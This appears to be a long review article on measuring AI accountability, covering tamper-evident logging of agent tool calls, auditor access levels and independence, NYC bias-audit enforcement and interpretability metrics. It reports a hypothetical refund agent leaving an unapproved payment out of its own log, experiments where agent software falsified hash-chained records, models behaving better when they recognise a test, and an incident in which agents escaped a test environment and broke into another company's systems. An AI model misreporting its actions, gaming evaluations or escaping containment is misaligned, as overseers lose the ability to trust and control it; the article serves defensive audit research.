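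The second study measured how much tamper-evident recording slows an agent down. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against the operator's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 milliseconds longer. A language model typically needs between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. These results suggest that good logging is fast enough to be practical, but they do not show that an auditor could reach a verdict from the log. For example, Aegis records which component made a call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

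The third study, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tests what an investigator can recover without any log. Each agent in a group gets its own secret key, which slightly shifts its choice of words, much like a watermark. Someone with the keys can estimate which agent wrote which part of a joint text. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

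Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. After the researchers removed all names from transcripts of failed tasks, the method identified the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without the hidden signals. It would therefore identify the wrong agent, or none, about three times out of four. With the names in place, the same procedures succeeded in 33% to 54% of cases. The method also requires every agent to carry the signal from the start, and the researchers did not test it against attempts to remove or forge the signal.

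Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card for immediate use, a short disclosure that accompanies an agent. It lists which actions the system records, which phases the records cover, which policies a program can check, how much of the chain of responsibility is available, what protects the records from changes, and what happens when logs are missing. The card has no scores, so it cannot be used to rank two agents, but it is harder to misread than a percentage. An accurate card for the refund agent would show that the log omits approvals, which a buyer could easily miss if shown only "100% action coverage".

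### Events that did not happen and events that nobody recorded

If the log contains no approval, either the employee never gave one or the log failed to capture it. Phase coverage cannot distinguish these cases, because its denominator is the number of phases that took place, which must already be known. Nian and colleagues call this an open measurement problem and suggest that systems may need to write a marker whenever a phase begins or ends. Action coverage has a similar weakness, because nobody can count the unrecorded actions from the record alone.

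Stronger integrity does not solve this. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) extends the framework from single actions to claims about many actions, such as "an employee approves every refund above €100". Such a claim can be supported, contradicted or undecidable. Two possible months at the shop illustrate the paper's argument. In one, the agent makes 40 refunds above €100, all with approval. In the other, it makes the same 40 and one more without approval, which it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, with valid signatures and hash chains, so no sound procedure can support the claim from the agent's log alone.

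Contradicting the claim takes less evidence than supporting it. One authenticated refund above €100 is enough if a complete, independent record of approvals has none for it. To support the claim, the shop needs a record that the agent does not write and that would show any payment missing from the agent's log, such as the bank's list of outgoing payments. If that list has 41 large refunds and the agent's log has 40, the log covers at most 98% of large refunds. The approvals need an independent record too, because an agent that logs its own approvals can log one that nobody gave. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with invented records and have not tested it.

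Experiments confirm that a log can be false even when its hash chain verifies. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one coding agent's software falsify its hash-chained records as it wrote them. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28. Gaps also arose without interference. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls that the model had made, because the software rejected some replies and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. *Hearsay* also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

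Comparing a record with a second one was a better way to detect alterations than reading it carefully. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and showed them to AI models and to people. One model spotted 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another spotted 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, spotted 37% and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. The researchers then used separate software to log the traffic between the agent's software and the model, and the programs the agent started. In a test with rules fixed in advance, a mechanical comparison of the two records detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

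Entries can also disappear in a crash. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and saves its decision before answering. If it cannot save the decision, it does not answer. Depending on the settings, the agent's software then either refuses the call or runs it and writes a gap marker, an entry recording that the call ran without a decision. For one kind of event, this marker lets a reviewer tell whether no decision was made or the decision was lost.

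Shaw induced 13 kinds of fault, including crashes and full disks, in 70 runs with about 156,000 requests. Every decision that the service returned was on record. For comparison, Shaw let the database confirm entries before saving them to disk. In five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that the service had already returned. The hash chains still verified because losing the newest entries does not break any link in a chain. Even in the safer design, the service recorded 287 decisions that never reached the requester and 4,548 that arrived too late, so an entry that allows a refund does not prove that the agent paid it.

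### The cost of keeping records

Recording takes time and storage. In Shaw's tests on one laptop, saving the decision took about 45% of the server's time per decision. The service could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation while answering 99% of requests within half a second. That is enough for a shop's refunds but could slow a company with thousands of busy agents. Dai and colleagues' second record needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two of the agents rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

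Privacy is a harder constraint, because a log that can settle disputes about refunds contains complaints, addresses and payment details, which make it a target for theft. It may also conflict with data protection law, which limits the collection of personal data to what is necessary. Nian and colleagues list possible remedies, including selective recording, redaction and encryption, but do not establish which of them leave enough detail for an audit. For example, the shop could store only a hash of each email, which is a short code computed from its text. If a customer produced the email, the shop could confirm that it was the one the agent had sent, but without the customer's copy, the shop could not tell from the hash what the agent had promised.

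Zhao and colleagues suggest that the independent record should keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. The shop can do the same with its own log by listing the fields each rule needs and recording only those. This adds the approval field and removes data that no rule uses. However, a future dispute may depend on a rule that the shop has not yet written. If the field needed for that rule was never recorded and left no other trace, no later analysis can recover it.

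## Auditability: what the auditor can see and how independent the audit is

The value of an audit depends on the auditor's access and independence as well as on the records. The shop might keep refund records complete enough to settle a dispute, but allow an outside auditor only to send test complaints, not to read the records. Or it might give full access to an auditor who earns most of their income from the shop.

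### Grades of access

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applied them to AI and added outside-the-box access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The output for any input | Running test cases and searching for inputs that make the system fail |
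| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | Using that information to guide the search |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal computations, and the ability to fine-tune it | Calculating which inputs are likely to cause failures, studying what the model represents, and retraining it to bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its origin and aiming tests at likely weaknesses |

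White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an auditor may have the documents without the model or the reverse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders often get only black-box access to the most advanced models, and only at the developer's discretion.

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that black-box tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because nobody can try every input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare answers to a sample of questions. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal computations reveal the user's politics. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers. Black-box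 results can also mislead if the developer knows the test questions and corrects only those answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The two positions are compatible, since documents and code alone may not show how the deployed system behaves. But the paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, which is too strong for current models. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model that can recognise a test may behave better during the test than after deployment.

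Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any computation on the model without being able to copy its weights, or having them work in a secure room at the company.

### How much deeper access helps

Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each grade of access allows, but do not measure how much the audits improve. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this improvement for three tasks. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, number of queries and access to the audited model.

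In the first task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so reading the weights would not replace testing more cases. If the bank's model refuses about 20% of both men and women, a sample of 100 of each gives the difference to within about 11 percentage points. With 10,000 of each, the margin is about 1 point.

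The second task was to detect a developer who secretly returned the model's response to a different input. The measure was the probability that the auditor rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's yes/no predictions stayed at 0.5, however many queries it made. On average, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, and seeing the internal layers together added about another 0.11.

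The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer improved the same measure by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Queries could replace only part of this access. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and one layer scored 0.92. Auditors with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. For some kinds of lie, more access lowered the score, possibly because the auditor learned details specific to its training examples.

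The first two tasks used small models and artificial data, and in all three the researchers trained the auditor using correct answers, which real auditors rarely have. The results still show that requiring a single grade of access would give auditors more than they need for some questions and too little for others.

### From access to evidence

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) treats an audit as a judgement on whether the available evidence supports a specific claim. For the refund agent, a claim might be that it pays the right sum for at least 95% of complaints with spelling mistakes. Black-box access may be enough to test that claim, but not a claim that the shop rechecks the agent after every update.

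Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed with the requirements in about 81% of the ratings, and their comments led to one more requirement. Nobody has yet tried the list in real audits, so it is unknown whether following it uncovers more faults.

The distinction between access and evidence began to matter in practice in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies committed to hosting embedded assessors. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes such assessors as independent evaluators with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make the results of this access useful.

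Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Although they worked on site, these limits restricted what they could find and what they could tell others.

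Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

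### Three kinds of independence

Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not, depending on the auditor's interests and relationships. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets conditions of this kind: an AI company should not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.

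Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that this is not enough when the audited system is an AI agent, particularly if the auditor also uses AI. They grade three kinds of independence on a scale of 0 to 3. The principal is whoever controls the auditor. The substrate is the set of technical components an AI system depends on, such as its language model, tools and hosting.

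| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records with an outside witness |
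| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from secure hardware that proves which program wrote them |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three because, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, anyone who wants an undeserved good verdict needs to exploit only the weakest point. If the shop's internal audit team rechecks refunds from the provider's logs using a second agent built on the same language model as the refund agent, the grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the audit gets a 0. It would still get a 0 if a regulator appointed the auditor but the auditor used the same model.

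If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. A person who rechecks refunds by hand shares no software with the agent, so that check gets a substrate grade of 3.

The lowest-grade rule avoids averaging, but it assumes that a 2 for the principal is comparable to a 2 for the substrate. Ghanem and Al-Bander's own model contradicts this. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 finds and reports at least 51.6% of each type of fault, whereas an audit with a 2 in every column finds and reports only 45.8% of the type it covers worst. The internal team's audit still gets the lower overall grade. A buyer should therefore ask for all three grades, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend.

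### How many auditors a panel is worth

Adding auditors helps less if they tend to miss the same faults. Let each of n auditors miss a fault with probability p, and let r be the correlation between any two auditors' misses. The effective number of auditors follows in four steps:

1. Record a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each auditor's result has variance p(1 − p).
2. The variance of the sum has n such terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms of r × p(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average: p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.
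3. For m independent auditors, the variance of the average is p(1 − p) / m.
4. Setting the two equal gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.5 this simplifies to 2n/(n + 1). Three auditors count as 1.5 independent ones, nine as 1.8 and 99 as 1.98. Adding more auditors never brings the total above two, and for any positive correlation r the limit is 1/r.

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine language models from seven families acted as judges. Their nine votes were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. The judges were scoring text, so the figure may differ for audits, but it suggests that buying models from different suppliers only partly reduces the correlation between their judgments.

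### The common-cause model

The formula does not explain why misses coincide. For that, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering, where engineers use it for backup systems that fail together. With probability γ, something that the reviewers share makes all of them miss a fault. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. The model then gives:

- one reviewer misses: p = γ + (1 − γ)q
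- two reviewers both miss: γ + (1 − γ)q²
- k reviewers all miss: γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

If the shared language model causes a joint miss 5% of the time and shared tools do so 2% of the time, γ is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. As the panel grows, the last term shrinks towards zero but γ remains. At that point, adding a reviewer who doesn't share these components helps more than adding another who does.

The same model produces the paper's most striking figure, that a conventional internal audit of an agent finds and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This is the output of a calculation with assumed values, not an observation:

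1. The agent and a second agent of the same model family each miss 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a common cause. So γ is 0.09 and q is about 0.011.
2. Both miss a fault with probability 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011², or about 9.01%.
3. Given that the first agent missed a fault, the second misses it too with probability 9.01/10, or 90.1%. It catches the other 9.9%.
4. The internal team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, and 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%.

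The result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% for common-cause shares of 80% to 95% and reporting rates of 40% to 80%. The model leaves out false alarms and any faults that human auditors find themselves. It also assumes that the audit never finds faults whose only evidence is a record that the operator can rewrite, so the audit's score of zero on half of the fault types is an assumption rather than a measurement.

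The claim that no panel size can get below γ is also uncertain. Reviewers may tend to miss the same faults because those faults are hard, though not impossible, to catch. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this point to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation is the same as in the experiment with nine judges, the common-cause model predicts that all reviewers on a panel of nine will miss the same 4.6% of faults, while a model based on difficulty predicts 0.9%. Both models give the same figures for one and two reviewers, so only tests with panels of three or more could distinguish between them.

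### Intact records with missing content

A record can earn the top grade for evidence and still cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements by Certisyn, a company that records the content of public web pages and computes a hash of each. Certisyn had made a total of 4,734 observations of 3,413 addresses. It excluded 82 addresses because its program might have read only part of the page. The program had stopped at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes for 74 of them, and the other eight involved compressed pages cut off at the same limit.

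The hash of a truncated page is correct for the part the program read, so the record would pass every integrity check, like the refund log that left out an unapproved payment.

Comparing page lengths can miss almost every change. Certisyn found 298 pages whose hash had changed between observations, and 294 of them had the same length as before.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask that each record state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it excludes and why. They report this separately from the grades because completeness and protection against tampering can vary independently.

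### Scorecards for companies and audits

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large AI models on how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the five main sources of each type of training data. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

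The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and fell in 2025, but changes in method make the years hard to compare. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and newly disclosed information accounted for much of the rise. In 2025 they changed the indicators, made several of them stricter and added companies. The added companies don't explain the whole fall, because six companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost between 2 and 37 points. The stricter indicators may explain part of it, but some companies also disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

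The index scores a company's public disclosure, not its AI system or an audit. A developer could score 95 by describing an unreliable model in detail, and another could score 14 despite giving a regulator full access in confidence. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the score also reflects how much effort a company put into the index.

Assurance levels rate the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, written for AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A higher level means more confidence in the verdict, whether it is good or bad. A level-four audit could conclude with high confidence that a system is dangerous, so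 a company that advertises only the level of its audit has not disclosed the result.

### New York City's mandatory bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The main metric is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio.

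The ratio scores the system, and publishing it is a form of disclosure, but the law does little to grade the audit itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the law's definition of an independent auditor covers only the principal, not shared technology or the quality of the evidence.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the audit reports and candidate notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because an employer without a published audit may be breaking the law or may have no tool that falls under it. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do.

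The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Neither figure can be generalized to all employers in the city without knowing how the 32 compare with the rest. Calculating a compliance rate would first require a list of employers who use the tools that doesn't depend on the employers' own decisions about whether the law applies to them.

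## Interpretability: whether a person can follow how the model works

An auditor with full access to a model's weights may still be unable to follow how the model uses them. Whether they can depends largely on the model's size and form, so the simplest interpretability metrics count its parts.

### Counting the parts of a small model

Suppose the bank tries a much simpler loan model that checks for four warning signs: a late payment in the past year, debts above half of yearly income, less than a year in the current job, and another open loan. It refuses anyone with at least two signs. The bank can write this model in three forms:

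- Points: each sign scores one point, and two points mean a refusal.
- Rules: "refuse if there is a late payment and high debt", and so on for all six pairs of signs.
- Decision tree: a series of yes/no questions, in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision.

Complexity is measured differently for each form. A points system is usually measured by its number of non-zero coefficients, which are the inputs that affect the sum. A tree is measured by its number of nodes (questions plus decisions) or its depth, which is the most questions any applicant can face. This table also covers a version that ignores other loans and refuses at two signs out of three.

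| Form | Count | Four signs | Three signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Non-zero coefficients | 4 | 3 |
| Rules | Rules | 6 | 3 |
| Tree | Nodes | 19 | 11 |
| Tree | Depth | 4 | 3 |

Every count correctly ranks the three-sign version as simpler. But counts from different forms can't be meaningfully compared. The three forms of the four-sign model make the same decision about every applicant, yet their main counts are 4, 6 and 19. The tree has more parts because it must repeat questions on different branches. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) therefore compares coefficients only between linear models and nodes only between trees.

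*Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) describes decision complexity, a count intended for all model families. It is the minimum number of parameters a classifier requires to make a prediction on a new case. The points version needs four weights and a cut-off. The tree can refuse some applicants after two questions, but the bank needs all nine questions to handle every applicant. Whether the tree counts as simpler than the points version therefore depends on whether "requires" covers only the questions used for one applicant or all nine.

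A model with few rules can still be hard to follow. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examined models that add up the contributions of many rules. Each rule was readable, but a single prediction could be hard to trace because several rules applied at once, some with opposing effects. In the six-rule loan model, an applicant with all four signs meets all six rules. An assessor should therefore check how many rules apply to a typical applicant as well as how many the model contains.

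Having fewer parts makes some models easier to analyse by computer, but not all. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that reducing the number of trees in a combined model makes exact answers to questions about its decisions easier to compute. With linear models, combining just two makes such questions intractable in general.

The number of inputs can be compared across model families, but it does not measure how the inputs interact. Suppose a loan model estimates a 4% chance of default for applicants with neither a late payment nor high debt, 10% with only a late payment, 8% with only high debt, and 26% with both. Adding the separate effects of a late payment (6 percentage points) and high debt (4 points) to the 4% baseline would give 14% for the last group, so the interaction contributes another 12 points.

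The H-statistic expresses an interaction as a share of the total variation that two inputs cause. In its squared form, with four equally large groups, the calculation is:

1. The average estimate is 12%, so the groups differ from it by −8, −2, −4 and +14 points. The squares add up to 280.
2. The average effects of the two inputs, taken separately, would give differences of −11, +1, −1 and +11.
3. What remains is +3, −3, −3 and +3, and these squares add up to 36.
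4. The interaction's share is 36/280, or 13%.

If the four estimates were 6%, 24%, 20% and 50%, the interaction would still add 12 points for applicants with both signs, but its share would drop to 3.6% because the separate effects are larger. *REPID* (2022) warns of this sensitivity. A credit officer who ignored the interaction would be off by the same 12 points for these applicants under either model, so the interaction's size in percentage points is worth reporting too.

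A model can be simplified with little loss of accuracy. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) removed terms from formulas that predict outcomes in four financial datasets. On the loan data, the main accuracy measure fell by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes it reasonable to ask a bank why it needs a more complex model, although the result may not hold for the bank's own data.

### Predicting what the model will do

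Counts describe only the model, whereas a simulation test measures whether people can predict the model's behaviour. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output, such as whether the loan model will refuse a given applicant. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and predicts what the model will do if the input changes, for example if the applicant has €5,000 less debt.

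A raw score on such a test can be misleading. If the bank refuses 20% of applicants, a credit officer who always predicts "accept" is right 80% of the time without understanding the model. An officer who knows a lot about lending but nothing about the model can also score well, because an accurate model usually gives the right answer.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people on equal numbers of cases in which the model was right and wrong, so guessing the true answer would match the model's answer only half the time. Their participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

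In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the effect of a change before and after seeing an explanation of the original output. The difference between rounds measures how much the explanations helped.

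The researchers tested five explanation methods in 39 user tests with 2,166 responses. Only two results were clearly positive:

- LIME, which lists the inputs that seem to matter most for one output, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. The margin of error was 9 points.
- Comparing the case with a typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 10 points, from about 63%, also with a margin of 9.

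These are two of 20 comparisons in the main results, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 20. The margins are also wide, so the study may have missed benefits from other methods. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly. In the film-review task, accuracy for explanations rated 5 out of 7 was somewhere between 3 points lower and 5 points higher than for those rated 4. A bank that only asks its staff whether they understand the loan model could therefore get a misleading answer.

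Because tests on people are slow, *ALMANACS* (2023) replaces them with an automated predictor that reads the explanations. This allows many more tests, but the results show which explanations help a program, not necessarily which help people. Tests on people may also use a simpler stand-in for the model being assessed. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 participants predicted the moves of a decision tree that served as a readable stand-in for a neural network playing Ms. Pac-Man. A high score shows that people can follow the tree, but the network may behave differently.

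### Whether a readable model helps people catch its errors

The bank might want a readable loan model so that its officers notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and only some participants saw its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model could explain differences between groups.

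The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The researchers measured simulation error as the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess of that prediction. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model had the lowest error. Those who saw all eight coefficients had the highest, so showing more of the model did not always make it easier to follow.

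Although people who saw the clear two-feature model understood it better, on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model followed theirs. Following the predictions more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who could not. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

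In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices themselves before seeing any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, those who saw the coefficients were again less likely to correct the error, but a message pointing out the unusual mix of rooms removed the significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The experiments used one simple model and members of the public, so trained credit officers might do better. They still show that predicting a model's output and catching its errors are separate abilities, which need separate tests.

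The measure for the second ability is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it. Most of the studies asked people to decide, showed them the AI's advice and let them change their decision. This allows two measures:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / cases where the person starts wrong and the advice is right

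relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite wrong advice / cases where the person starts right and the advice is wrong

Suppose a credit officer reviews 200 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. The officer and the model are both right on 130 and both wrong on 10. On 40, only the model is right, and the officer switches to the model's answer in 30 of them. On the other 20, only the officer is right, and keeps that answer in 8. Relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 40%.

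The advice raises the officer's accuracy from 75% to 84%, but an officer who simply copied the model would reach 85%, with a relative self-reliance of zero. The bank therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether the officer would catch the model's errors. It needs to test the officer on cases in which it knows the model is wrong.

Recent studies mostly add explanations to an AI's advice without changing the model. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. Adding explanations improved people's performance by 0.09 standard deviations compared with AI advice alone. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, that is an improvement of about 0.9 points. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 standard deviations and not clearly different from zero.

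Explanations may help more on some tasks than on others. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) had 4,302 people classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. But people can also perform better just by following the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there was no evidence that they helped people tell the two apart.

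Raees and Papangelis report better results for designs that make people think before they accept advice. This fits the third apartment experiment, in which people made their own estimates first. However, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, and about a third simulated the AI.

### Describing features inside a large network

Nobody can work through the billions of calculations behind one answer from the refund agent's language model, so researchers try to describe parts of the model. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature might be active when a text mentions damaged goods.

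Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use a standard procedure to score how well a description fits a feature:

1. A language model reads texts on which the feature is active and writes a description.
2. The researchers assemble other texts, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random.
3. The language model uses the description to predict which of these texts activate the feature.
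4. The share of correct predictions is the score.

If the language model is right about 84 of 100 texts, the score is 0.84. This is a simulation test for one feature, with a language model in place of the person. It measures whether the description predicts when the feature is active, but not what the feature does, so the "damaged goods" feature could have a perfect score and no influence on whether the agent pays.

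Developers of autoencoders have mostly relied on two proxies, which are how few features are active at a time and how well those features preserve the original model's behaviour. One measure of the latter is

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the language model's prediction error in normal use, H* is the error when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activity, and H₀ is the error when zeros replace it. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the autoencoder recovers (2.4 − 10.0) / (2.0 − 10.0), or 95%.

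Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such proxies predict usefulness. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and scored them on eight metrics, including how well they isolate a known concept and how well they help remove unwanted knowledge from a model. Better proxy scores did not reliably lead to better results. A type called Matryoshka was slightly worse at reconstruction for a given number of active features, but came first on five of the eight metrics at the usual settings. Simpler methods beat all the autoencoders on several tasks.

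Some of the metrics behind this result have since turned out to be weak. Chanin (2026), a contributor to SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of them measure whether switching off a few features removes one concept and leaves others intact. At some settings, both gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained, which would make an untrained one look better. These tests account for two of Matryoshka's five first places. The finding that proxies are unreliable doesn't depend entirely on these two tests, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appeared.

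Chanin also repeated each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation s of the five scores determines how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is meaningful:

minimum reliable difference = 3.93 × s

For the description score, s was 0.004, so differences below about 0.016 may be noise. For one version of the switching-off tests, the threshold was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094. When Chanin compared four similar autoencoders, only seven of 34 measures could distinguish them with confidence. A supplier's claim that its features are slightly more interpretable than a competitor's therefore needs support from repeated runs.

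### Testing a circuit by intervening on it

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers believe performs a particular task inside the network. They can test this by changing the network and observing what happens. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such methods, uses unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John are at a store, John hands over an apple, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary", the person who receives it. The test keeps the circuit running on the original sentence and replaces the activity of everything else in the network with what it would be for an altered sentence with a different answer. If the circuit performs the task, the model should still favour "Mary".

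The score is called faithfulness, here meaning agreement between the circuit and the whole network:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty))

Here m measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the altered one, and in the "empty" circuit the researchers replace everything. If m is 4 for the whole network, −4 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed circuit, then f = 7/8, or 0.875.

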